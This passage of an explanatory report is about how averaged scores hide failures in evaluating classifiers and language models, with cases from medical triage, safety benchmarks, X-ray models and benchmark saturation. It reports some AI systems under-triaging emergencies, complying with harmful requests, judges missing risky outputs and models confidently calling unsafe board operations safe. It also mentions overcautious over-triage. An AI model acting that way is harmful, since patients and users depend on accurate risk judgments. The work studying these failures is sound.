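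Accuracy gives false positives and false negatives equal weight. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that maximizing accuracy minimizes expected loss when the two errors are equally bad. In criminal sentencing, for example, this would mean treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

If the scores are calibrated, the costs also determine the right threshold. Calibrated scores match observed frequencies, so about 30% of the cases with a score of 0.3 are truly positive. Passing a case with score p has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_alarm. Flagging therefore has the lower expected cost when p is above C_alarm/(C_alarm + C_miss). If a miss has nine times the cost of a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) notes that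 calibration makes it possible to work out a new threshold when the costs or the prevalence change.

Picking the threshold with the best F1 implicitly sets how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. F1 is twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of flagged cases and truly positive cases. Flagging one more case with score p adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, which raises F1 only if p is more than half the current F1. If Airbnb's model were calibrated, its best F1 of 0.902 would put the threshold at about 0.45, which is right if a miss is about 1.2 times as bad as a false alarm. Airbnb probably wants a higher threshold, and a threat filter would need a much lower one.

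Cost ratios can reverse a ranking even when the accuracy gap is large. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared a tuned language model with 8 billion parameters to XGBoost, a much simpler method that used only structured data such as vital signs. The study used records of 14,832 visits to a children's emergency department in Korea, where nurses had assigned each visit one of five urgency levels. The last three rows below apply the cost formula to the study's counts, with the cost of a false alarm set to 1.

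| | Tuned language model | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over five levels | 58.6% | 69.4% |
| Urgent visits rated non-urgent (misses) | 1,128 | 1,542 |
| Non-urgent visits rated urgent (false alarms) | 2,415 | 1,233 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 1 | 3,543 | 2,775 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 3 | 5,799 | 5,859 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 | 13,695 | 16,653 |

The less accurate model is the better choice if a miss does more harm than about 2.9 false alarms, which seems likely when a miss sends a seriously ill child to the back of the queue. Lee and colleagues partly built in this result by penalizing the language model more for underrating urgency than for overrating it. They also compared the models at only one setting each. XGBoost can give a probability for each urgency level, so shifting its thresholds might have reduced its misses too.

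The answer also depends on which misses count as dangerous. The table separates the three most urgent levels from the other two. XGBoost correctly put 52% of the most urgent cases in the top level, compared with 38% for the language model. A hospital that treats only the top level immediately would have reason to prefer XGBoost.

### Missed emergencies in medical triage

Some medical studies now report missed emergencies separately from accuracy. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) made missed emergencies the main result of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. They gave each chatbot 112 synthetic psychiatric cases at four levels of urgency, including 28 emergencies. Accuracy ranged from 42.0% to 71.8%, but the chatbots together underrated only 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. In all 23, the chatbot recommended an assessment within 24 to 48 hours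 instead of immediately. Of the 786 errors across all levels, 763 overrated the urgency.

A chatbot could therefore be wrong about half the time and still miss few emergencies. Accuracy and emergency recognition also did not consistently rise and fall together between versions. The newer Gemini Pro was 25.0 points more accurate than the older one, but its emergency recognition rate was 3.6 points lower. The newer Claude Sonnet was 5.4 points less accurate, but its recognition rate was 7.1 points higher. Each chatbot was tested on only 28 emergencies, so these differences in recognition amount to about one case for Gemini and two for Claude, and chance could explain them. But Gemini's large gain in accuracy clearly came from the less urgent cases.

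Most of the variation between chatbots seems to come from where they set the thresholds between urgency levels. They ranked the cases in a similar order, but those that missed fewer emergencies tended to overrate the urgency of other cases more. When Weilnhammer and colleagues adjusted each chatbot's thresholds, accuracy rose without increasing the number of missed emergencies, although they tested this only on reworded versions of the same cases.

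*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in OpenAI's consumer health tool. The tool was right in 93.0% of responses to semi-urgent cases but underrated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies. Across all cases with one clear answer, it was right in 318 of 480 responses, or 66%. That is higher than the 53% average in the psychiatric study, yet the share of missed emergencies was more than nine times as large. The two studies used different cases, so these results can't rank the systems, but they show that accuracy can be a poor guide to missed emergencies.

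The 52% miss rate is fragile. The 64 responses covered only two medical scenarios, and an asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a supplementary test of textbook emergencies such as stroke, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also notes that the test required single-letter answers and banned clarifying questions, unlike an ordinary conversation. In the psychiatric study, format made little difference. The chatbots recognized 96.2% of emergencies when Weilnhammer and colleagues asked for a free-text recommendation, and 94.4% when they asked for a letter.

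### Unclear answers that count as half safe

Averages can also hide harm when the model under test answers requests instead of classifying them. Shaik, Li and Luo (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, ran five benchmarks on 26 small models with 124 million to 4 billion parameters. On the safety benchmarks, another model judges each answer. A harmful answer gets 0, a safe one gets 1, and an unclear one gets 0.5, even if it is gibberish. Their results include some exact ties:

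| Benchmark and model | Average score | Harmful | Unclear | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AirBench, GPT-2 Medium | 0.54 | 14% | 64% | 22% |
| AirBench, Llama 3.2-1B | 0.54 | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| HarmBench, Gemma 3-1B | 0.79 | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| HarmBench, Llama 3.2-1B | 0.79 | 10% | 23% | 68% |

On AirBench, Llama gave three times as many harmful answers as GPT-2 Medium, and on HarmBench it gave about ten times as many as Gemma. GPT-2 Medium, a model from 2019, often can't produce a relevant answer. Its irrelevant answers do no harm, so its low rate of harmful answers is real, but it isn't evidence that the model recognizes dangerous requests.

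The AirBench tie disappears if unclear answers are scored any other way. If they count as safe, GPT-2 Medium leads 0.86 to 0.58. If they count as harmful, Llama leads 0.50 to 0.22. Shaik and colleagues suggest multiplying the average by the share of clear answers, which gives 0.19 for GPT-2 Medium and 0.49 for Llama. This penalizes incoherence, but it also puts GPT-2 Medium far behind even though it gave a third as many harmful answers as Llama. The separate shares of safe, unclear and harmful answers are more useful than any of these averages, and Shaik and colleagues also recommend reporting the unclear share.

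The problem is worst for small models on complicated prompts. Models with 7 billion parameters or more gave far fewer unclear answers on AirBench. Only 6% of answers from 16 of the small models were unclear on a set of short, plainly dangerous prompts, compared with 55% on HarmBench. When a small model ties with a frontier model on a benchmark like HarmBench, much of its score may therefore come from answers that the judge couldn't interpret.

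Two models could also get the same safety score when only one of them produces risky outputs, if the judge grading them misses those outputs. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) had a language model grade 54 outputs from three models. The judge agreed with Reynolds's safety-risk labels on 72.2% of the outputs but identified none of the 11 that Reynolds had labelled risky. A judge that always answered "no risk" would have agreed on 79.6%. These percentages are rough because the pilot used only 18 test items, and Reynolds alone wrote the items and all the labels.

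## Which groups of cases can an average conceal?

An average can conceal almost any group of cases that is small enough, and even a large group if nobody has labelled it. A slice is a subset of cases that share a property, such as a language, a disease subtype or a kind of request. Overall accuracy is a weighted sum over slices:

A = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Here wᵢ is the share of test items in slice i, and aᵢ is the model's accuracy on those items. If accuracy on a slice with 2% of the items falls from 95% to 65%, overall accuracy falls by 0.02 × 30, or 0.6 points. A gain of about 0.6 points on the other 98% offsets this, so a model with this weakness can have the same average as one with no weak slice.

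The overall score limits how badly a model can do on any one group of cases. A group can't contain more errors than the whole test, so its error rate is at most the overall error rate divided by the group's share of the items. A model that is 95% accurate overall can get at most half the items wrong in a group that makes up 10% of the test, but it could get every item wrong in a group that makes up 5% or less.

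Recall is also a weighted average, but each group's weight is its share of the truly positive cases. Suppose 5 of the 100 harmful messages in the invented 1,000-message test are death threats. If one classifier catches all five and another misses them, but their results are otherwise the same, the second has a recall 5 percentage points lower and an accuracy only 0.5 points lower.

A separate score for the slice helps only if the slice has enough items. In a 1,000-item test, a 2% slice has 20. If the model gets 65% of them right, the 95% confidence interval extends about 21 points either way, from 44% to 86%. This shows that the model does worse here than its usual 95% accuracy, but not how much worse. Narrowing the interval to 5 points either way takes about 350 items from the slice. A test that samples cases at random would need about 17,500 items to include 350 from the slice, so collecting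 extra cases from the slice itself takes much less work.

Errors can cluster in small slices of ordinary benchmarks. *Not All Irregularity Is Equal* (2026) describes two systems that inflect Japanese verbs with nearly 98% accuracy, but whose errors cluster in a few rare verb classes. The paper divides a slice's share of the errors by its share of the data. If a model gets 65% right on a 2% slice and 95% on everything else, the slice contains 12.5% of the errors, so the ratio is 6.25. The ratio is good for spotting concentrated errors, but it also rises when a model improves on everything except the slice, so the slice's own error rate is more useful for a safety filter.

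### Hidden stratification

These calculations require knowing which items belong to the slice. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) studied unrecognized subsets, which it calls hidden stratification. For example, the single label "lung cancer" covers tumours that differ in appearance and in how dangerous they are. The study found performance gaps of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of this kind.

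One of their cases is a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. It had an AUROC of 0.994 and caught 98.1% of 643 fractures. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by location and appearance. Recall was 91.1% on 81 cervical fractures (those in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% on 38 subtle ones. These figures imply that the model missed about 12 fractures, about 7 of them cervical, although cervical fractures were only 13% of the total.

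A chest X-ray model had an AUROC of 0.87 for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A radiologist who reviewed its errors found that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUROC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. This gap is dangerous because untreated pneumothorax can kill, while treated cases are usually benign. Since 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, the overall score mostly reflected already-treated patients.

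A hidden slice can also be large. In a set of bone and joint X-rays, degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases. The AUROC was 0.76 for this disease, against 0.91 overall. Some of that gap may come from bad labels, because the dataset's original labels marked only 60% of these cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also doubt that the gap matters much to patients, since the disease is rarely an urgent finding.

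They describe three ways to look for hidden slices:

- In *schema completion*, an expert lists the subtypes in advance and labels the test set accordingly. This revealed the hip-fracture gap, but it can't reveal a subtype that the expert leaves off the list.
- In *error auditing*, a person reads through the model's mistakes and looks for patterns. This is how the radiologist noticed the missing chest drains. It takes less labelling, but a rare subtype may produce too few mistakes for anyone to see a pattern.
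- In *algorithmic measurement*, a program groups similar cases and compares error rates between the groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues clustered the pneumothorax cases by the model's internal features. Only 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. On the bone and joint X-rays, the same method barely separated the subtypes.

### Finding slices without labels

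Later methods differ mainly in what they cluster. *AIA²* (2026) clusters inputs by both their content and the model's outputs, because using content alone leaves out how the model behaves, and using outputs alone groups unrelated inputs together.

Grouping cases by a model's internal features may also miss failures. Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, point out that training teaches a network to ignore irrelevant variation, so its features may no longer contain the image flaw that caused an error. They instead grouped X-rays by image frequencies, roughly the balance of coarse and fine detail. AUROC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same size and class balance, sometimes nearly twice as much, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The groups are hard to interpret, though,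 because visible or demographic differences did not readily account for the gaps.

A doctor can act on "darker skin" more easily than on a frequency profile. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses models that first predict readable concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then derive a diagnosis from them. It groups errors that share the same concept mistakes, so each group comes with an explanation. The method requires this two-step design, which most language models lack.

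People can also help with the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) had a program choose which comments from a dataset of toxic comments an annotator should assign to a slice. With labels for 250 of 12,504 comments, or 2%, the best set-up recognized members of one slice with 85.8% accuracy. In another set-up, slices with obvious vocabulary, such as comments about women or Christians, took a few hundred labels, while recognition of a slice defined by readers' sad reactions hardly improved with fewer than 1,000. Because people had already defined all these slices, the experiment shows how few labels it can take to recognize a known slice but doesn't test how reliably one can discover an unknown one.

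Most of these methods look for cases where one model performs poorly, but checking a parity claim requires cases where two models differ. *BehaviorBox* (2025) searches for those automatically, though in text prediction rather than classification.

### Cases with missing information

Slices can also differ in what a correct answer requires. *BoardSafety* (Yang, Wang and Liu, 2026) tested whether language models can tell if an operation is safe for a particular electronics development board. For example, a 9-volt supply suits one Arduino board but exceeds the 5.5-volt limit of another. Models had to classify each of 298 scenarios as "safe", "unsafe" or "insufficient information", and the correct answers follow from the manufacturers' documents.

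The results below are for the two best models, using a prompt that contained the board's rules and a request for step-by-step reasons. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Scenario | Items | Gemma-3-12B correct | Qwen3-4B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation breaks a limit | 113 | 87 (77%) | 75 (66%) |
| Operation is well within limits | 58 | 50 (86%) | 53 (91%) |
| Information is missing | 41 | 8 (20%) | 6 (15%) |
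| Same set-up on two different boards | 32 | 26 (81%) | 23 (72%) |
| Value is close to a limit | 30 | 19 (63%) | 20 (67%) |
| Manufacturer explicitly permits it | 24 | 16 (67%) | 19 (79%) |
| All | 298 | 206 (69%) | 196 (66%) |

Gemma-3-12B was right 69.1% of the time overall but only 19.5% of the time when the scenario left out a necessary value. These 41 items make up 14% of the test, so the model's errors on them lower its average. But even if it had got all of them wrong, its overall score would still have been 66%.

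With only 41 items, the 95% interval for the 19.5% score runs from about 10% to 34%, which is still far below the overall score. All six models in the study had the same weakness. They answered "insufficient information" in at most 4% of all scenarios, and 26 of the 27 scenarios that every model got wrong had missing information. Some of the wrong answers were presumably "unsafe", which is merely overcautious, but a confident "safe" could destroy the board.

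The table also shows that a small gap in the average can hide a larger one on the cases that matter for safety. Qwen3-4B got 10 fewer items right than Gemma-3-12B overall, but 12 fewer among the operations that break a limit. It made up some of the difference on safe operations.

### Averages over several benchmarks

An average can also conceal a failure on a whole benchmark. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages five benchmarks with equal weight. In results that the Future of Life Institute retrieved in November 2025, xAI's Grok-4 averaged 0.84. It scored between 0.92 and 0.97 on four benchmarks but only 0.40 on HarmBench, which tests whether a model goes along with harmful requests. A model that scored 0.84 on all five would have the same average. If Grok-4 had scored zero on HarmBench, its average would still have been 0.76.

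Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tied at 0.91 in the same results, and their scores on individual benchmarks were closer. They scored 0.65 and 0.66 on HarmBench and differed by at most 0.03 on the other benchmarks. The average compared these two models fairly, but it made both look safer on harmful requests than they were. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the scores only illustrate the arithmetic here.

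### One number for unevenness

If a single average hides uneven performance, a second number might reveal it. Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, propose one called HARMONY. They first divide a benchmark into groups of questions to which the model responds similarly. Each group then gets a closeness score

Kᵢ = exp(−((aᵢ − A)/b)²)

which is near 1 if the group's accuracy aᵢ is close to the overall accuracy A, and near 0 if it is far away. The bandwidth b sets how far counts as far. It is about 1.48 times the median absolute deviation of the group accuracies, a measure of their typical spread, with a minimum of 0.02. Multiplying each Kᵢ by the group's share wᵢ and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives weights pᵢ. HARMONY is the normalized entropy of these weights:

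H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

It equals 1 when all k groups have the same weight, and it approaches 0 when one group has nearly all of it.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues computed HARMONY for 36 models on 19 benchmarks. They then removed questions that were too similar to others, which made the mix of topics more even. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions on general topics, but changed substantially on PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. The PubMedQA changes were often statistically significant. A PubMedQA score therefore depends heavily on which topics are common in the benchmark, and HARMONY is useful for detecting this.

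HARMONY is much less useful for finding a small failing slice. Suppose a benchmark has nine slices with 11% of the items each and a tenth with 1%. If accuracy is 95% on all ten, HARMONY is 0.969, which is below 1 only because the slices differ in size. If accuracy on the small slice falls to 40%, the average falls by 0.55 percentage points and HARMONY falls to 0.954. HARMONY ranged from 0.757 to 0.951 among five Qwen3 models on one set of college biology questions, so a drop of 0.015 would be easy to miss.

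HARMONY would also be 0.954 if accuracy on the small slice were 85%, or even 100%, although Uzunoğlu and colleagues argue that the measure is particularly sensitive to small regions of poor performance. The formula gives almost no weight to any slice far from the average, whether the model does much worse on it or much better, and removing a 1% slice from the calculation hardly changes the entropy.

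A high HARMONY value doesn't mean that a model is good, either. The smallest Qwen3 model had the 0.951 in biology, but it got only 46% to 51% right on each topic. The largest got 91% right overall and had a HARMONY of 0.859. Uzunoğlu and colleagues present the measure as a complement to scores by topic.

Their tables of scores by topic are more informative. On BoolQ, Qwen3-4B scored 85.0% and Gemma 3 12B scored 85.3%, and the two models differed by at most 1.7 points on each of ten topics. Qwen3-4B matched a model three times its size, at least at the level of broad topics.

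### Worst-slice scores and chance

A simpler remedy is to report the lowest slice score next to the average. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) recommends this for studies that use language models to simulate survey respondents, because the lowest score belongs to the group that errors are most likely to harm. Standard leaderboards rarely include such figures, according to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026).

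Models with nearly equal average accuracy can differ much more on the group of cases they classify worst. In *Beyond Metadata*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training a classifier to recognize seven kinds of skin lesion. Two of the methods gave balanced accuracies (the mean of the accuracies for each kind of lesion) of 69.5% and 69.0%, but their accuracies on the worst group, defined by age, sex or the lesion's place on the body, were 41.0% and 28.0%.

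Unlike HARMONY, a worst-slice score falls by one point for every point the weakest slice loses. But it depends on which slices people choose and how small a slice they allow. Li and colleagues sensibly exclude very small slices, since a score from a few cases is mostly noise, but those are the slices an average hides best. Including them doesn't solve the problem, because a subgroup of thirty people can't support a strong claim in either direction, as *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness* also warns.

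A serious objection to searching for weak slices is that anyone who checks enough of them will find some that look bad by chance. Two Gemma 3 models, with 12 billion and 27 billion parameters, tied at 70.4% on a set of anatomy questions. On the 14 questions about neurological disorders, the smaller model got 8 right (57.1%) and the larger got 10 (71.4%), so the 14-point gap was a difference of two correct answers.

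Suppose a model is 95% accurate on every kind of case, and we divide a 1,000-item test into 50 slices of 20. The probability that at least one slice will score 80% or lower by chance is 55%. The probability that at least one will score 65% or lower is only about 0.2%.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) found the same problem in real data in *Measurement Under Selection*. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 115 questions about long documents and checked 34 properties of the questions, such as their topic or how many names and numbers the document contained. In the part of the data they used for the search, 20 of the 34 properties were associated with a difference of at least 10 percentage points in the error rate. Only one of those 20 differences was statistically significant when tested alone, and none was significant after a correction for the number of properties. The difference that was significant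 alone shrank from 36 points to 5 in the data they had set aside.

Researchers can keep looking for weak groups if they confirm each finding on fresh data. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) included a control for false discoveries, and *SubROC* (2025) searches one part of the data, tests its findings on another and corrects for the number of slices. Real weaknesses can pass such checks. In a second experiment by Repantis and colleagues, the model had to find a code by following links between tables. It failed on 65% of the questions that took a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others, and the difference held up in the separate data.

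Strict checks also reject some real weaknesses. With samples of 115 to 160 questions, the procedure that Repantis and colleagues tested would confirm a true gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. The gap would have to be 36 to 47 points for the procedure to confirm it about 80% of the time. If an audit of this size confirms no weaknesses, that is therefore only weak evidence that there are none.

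For a safety classifier, checking a false lead usually takes a few hundred extra test items, while missing a real weakness can be much worse. Testers can therefore follow up suspicious slices even when the evidence is weak, and save the strict standard for the fresh data. Finding obviously dangerous slices, such as death threats or untreated pneumothorax, shouldn't depend on a search. Testers can name them beforehand and collect enough cases of each, which also makes it easier to compare several slices formally.

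### Do small models have wider gaps?

The evidence is limited and mixed. *Sci-Rho* (2026), a benchmark of science problems with figures, compares accuracy in several languages with accuracy in English. Smaller models' accuracy fell most in Swahili, which is rare in training data, while the accuracy of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 barely fell in any language. This pattern is consistent with small models learning rare material less well. However, the small models also had much lower average scores than GPT-5.4, so the results don't show whether models with equal averages would differ in this way.

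*Sci-Rho* tests models on several variants of each problem and reports a worst-case score, which is lower when a model solves the variants inconsistently. It includes one pair of models with similar averages, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and Qwen3.5-27B. The larger model's score dropped much further from average to worst case in every subject. The models differ in more than size, because the larger one uses only about 10 billion of its 122 billion parameters at a time.

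HARMONY does not consistently rise or fall with model size. Larger models performed less evenly across topics than smaller ones in the Qwen and Llama families, but more evenly in the Gemma and OLMo families. None of these models has more than 70 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

*BoardSafety* doesn't test a frontier model either, but one of its quality checks suggests how such a model might do on scenarios with missing information. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 label 220 of the scenarios without seeing the reference answers, and its labels matched 209 of them (95%). It therefore can't have failed on most of the scenarios with missing information unless the sample contained very few of them. However, the check took place before the final repairs to the benchmark, and a version of GPT-5.6 had helped to extract the rules. In any case, 95% agreement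 is far above the score of a model that gets 69% right, so comparing the two wouldn't show what equal averages can hide.

None of these studies compares a small, specially trained classifier with a frontier model that has the same average on each group of cases. The nearest example is RoBERTa, which beat the best large model on actual threats but did much worse on the rare "unclear" texts. That result, like the effect of compression on unusual cases, suggests looking first at the kinds of case that were scarce in the small model's training data. A developer who trained the small model can count those cases, which is rarely possible for a frontier model that someone else built.

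## What does a tie mean on a benchmark that top models have nearly solved?

A tie may mean that both models have mastered the task, that most of the remaining "errors" are mistakes in the test's labels, or that the test is too small or too easy to reveal a difference. We can't determine which from the scores alone.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score any model has reached on it. If the scores are close but leave plenty of room for improvement, the paper calls the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model might still outscore the others. The paper doesn't define saturation by human performance, since human scores are often missing or unreliable, and models that outscore humans can still differ from one another.

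Top models have nearly solved Math-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. On the leaderboard that Akhtar and colleagues used, OpenAI's o3 scored 99.2% and Claude Opus 4 scored 98.2%. Claude Opus 4 therefore got 9 problems wrong, more than twice as many as o3, which got 4 wrong. Two filters with these error rates would make about 18,000 and 8,000 errors in a million messages. We can't conclude that o3 is better, though, because chance could easily produce a difference of five problems. A one-point gap at this level would be statistically significant only on a test of about 1,000 problems.

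### When the labels are wrong

Wrong labels can account for most of a highly accurate model's apparent errors, and they can also hide a real difference between two models. Suppose classifiers A and B both score 96.5% on 1,000 messages, 30 of which have the wrong yes/no label. A classifies all 30 mislabelled messages correctly, so these are counted as errors, and it makes 5 mistakes on the other messages, for a total of 35 counted errors. B classifies 20 of the mislabelled messages correctly and makes 15 mistakes on the correctly labelled ones, so it also has 35 counted errors. But B's answers on the remaining 10 mislabelled messages match the wrong labels, so B has made 25 real mistakes to A's 5.

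Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, measured how common flawed questions are in 15 older benchmarks. They gave each question to several frontier models, inspected every question that at least one model got wrong, and corrected or removed the flawed ones. In a sample of 300 arithmetic word problems from the SVAMP benchmark, they removed 27 and corrected 3. One problem states that there are 14 bags of cookies and then asks how many bags there are, but the official answer was 2. The share of flawed questions in SVAMP was larger than the share that frontier models got wrong.

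On most of the 15 benchmarks, label noise accounted for more than half of the models' failures. The rest were real errors, and some followed a pattern. When a question asked which of two events happened second, several models gave the first event more than 85% of the time. Most models also failed a question that asked whether the pen or the coffee got full of ink when someone stirred coffee with a pen. These were the frontier models of January 2025, and current ones may well get such questions right. Still, dismissing the last 5% of errors as label noise would have meant missing a consistent failure on a simple task.

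Correcting a benchmark's labels usually changes scores more than rankings. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) tested 103 image classifiers on a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a set of images that earlier models tended to get wrong. About half of the best model's errors were on images for which the benchmark accepted no correct answer. Accepting additional correct answers raised that model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. The rankings before and after correction had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.90, which means about one pair of models in 20 changed order. Most of these pairs probably had similar scores, as do any two models that are claimed to be tied.

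Label corrections can also cancel out. On one set of images, they raised the same model's score by only one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%. They turned 26% of its errors into right answers but also turned 13% of its right answers into errors, because those answers had matched original labels for objects that weren't in the picture.

Results for multiple-choice tests are similar. *BenchMarker* (2026) ranked 10 language models on 12 benchmarks and removed badly written questions. Models moved by up to two places, more than when the same number of questions was removed at random.

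Rankings on yes/no tests can be less stable. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled a benchmark of yes/no questions about whether a given object appears in a picture. The models' rankings by precision and by recall stayed roughly the same, but some of the top models by F1 score, including InternVL2.5-8B, dropped to the bottom of that ranking. The label errors were unevenly divided between "yes" and "no" answers, so correcting them changed the balance of false negatives and false positives. In one part of the benchmark, false positives almost doubled for most models.

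Label errors can favour a model that has learned to reproduce them. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) summarizes a 2021 study by Northcutt and colleagues in which correcting the labels left model rankings on two full image benchmarks unchanged. But when they raised the proportion of originally mislabelled images by 6 percentage points, the small ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50. Northcutt and colleagues explain that larger models had learned more of the systematic labelling mistakes in their training data, so their scores fell more when the test labels were corrected.

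When a small model is said to match a frontier model, the small model is more likely to benefit from errors in the test's labels, because its training examples often come from the same source as the test. If annotators repeatedly mislabel one kind of threat, the small model can learn the mistake and get credit for it, while the frontier model loses points for answering correctly. Some apparent mistakes may be legitimate local conventions, so someone who knows the policy has to check the disputed labels.

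Checking every label takes a lot of work, but statistical methods can narrow the search. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the answers of 114 models to flag suspicious items in seven benchmarks. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The paper also warns that developers often build new benchmarks from old ones and copy the errors along with the questions.

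### Measuring saturation

Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the top models cluster with an index from 0 to 1. They calculate it as follows:

1. Take the best score on the benchmark, s₁, and the fifth best, s₅.
2. Replace the number of test items, n, with a smaller effective number, n_eff = √n.
3. Estimate the standard error of the difference, SE = √[s₁(1 − s₁)/n_eff + s₅(1 − s₅)/n_eff].
4. Divide the gap between the scores by this standard error, R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE.
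5. Calculate the index, S = exp(−R²).

If the gap is small compared with the standard error, R is near 0 and the index is near 1. Akhtar and colleagues call the index very high at 0.9 or above, high from 0.7 up to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 up to 0.7, low from 0.01 up to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

Suppose the best model scores 92% on a test of 10,000 items and the fifth best scores 90%. The effective number of items is 100, so the standard error of the gap is about 4.0 points. R, the gap divided by its standard error, is 0.49, and the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. If all 10,000 items count, the standard error is 0.40 points, R is 4.9, and the index is almost zero. Whether the same two scores show a clear difference between the models therefore depends on how many items are counted.

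Akhtar and colleagues reduce the item count because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest ones to look unsaturated simply because of their size. The reduction is a practical choice and doesn't estimate how much information the items contain. There are good statistical reasons to count related items as fewer, but that correction is usually smaller. In Miller's example of a reading-comprehension test, it tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to dividing the number of items by 9. Akhtar and colleagues' formula divides 10,000 items by 100.

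The choice matters for real benchmarks too. The table below lists five that Akhtar and colleagues worked through. The last column applies their formula with every item counted.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between best and fifth best | Published index | Index if all items count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-500 | 500 | 1.0 points | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
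| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | almost 0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | almost 0 |

The published figure for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, suggests that the reduction in the number of items is too severe. Akhtar and colleagues say this benchmark still separates models well, but with fewer items, the 11.4-point gap between the best and fifth-best models is only 1.2 standard errors. That is below the 1.96 limit in their own test for statistical similarity, so the two models would be indistinguishable.

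Their sensitivity analysis shows that a benchmark's category depends heavily on this choice. When all items count, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same category. Counting more items can only lower the index, so the other 49 all look less saturated. Even using the top three models instead of the top five leaves only 48.3% in the same category. The order of the benchmarks is much more stable, with a rank correlation of 0.92 in both cases. The index is therefore reasonable for comparing the saturation of two benchmarks but poor for deciding whether a particular benchmark is saturated.

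### What the 60 benchmarks show

With the reduced number of items, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high. That total is striking largely because of how the formula treats test size, and it is probably too high for the reasons above. It also includes benchmarks where scores have stagnated, because the index measures only how close the top scores are. LiveBench, for example, has an index of 0.99 although the best models get only about 79% on it.

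Larger tests were less saturated. This result follows partly from the formula, in which a test with 16 times as many items has half the standard error, even after the reduction. The advice to use larger tests is still sound, because more items make real differences between models easier to detect.

The evidence that older benchmarks are more saturated is weaker. Akhtar and colleagues found high saturation in 42.9% of benchmarks released within the past two years and 54.5% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. However, age was one of the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that also included test size and other properties. The study can't establish whether older tests saturate because developers keep optimizing for them, though one would expect this.

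Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests were about as saturated as public ones, and they conclude that secrecy alone doesn't prevent saturation. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a substantial benefit. Secrecy may also be worthwhile because it can keep test items out of a model's training data. Their presence there, called contamination, is one possible cause of high scores.

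The index compares only the top five models, so a benchmark that can't separate them may still separate them from a small model. If the small model scores well below them, the difference is real. A tie is only weak evidence that the small model is as capable as the top models, because the benchmark can't distinguish the top models from one another.

### When saturation is good news

Akhtar and colleagues stress that saturation is not bad in itself. If a test is valid and covers the task well, scores near the ceiling may mean that models can now do the task reliably. Saturation is a problem when scores converge because the test is too noisy or too narrow.

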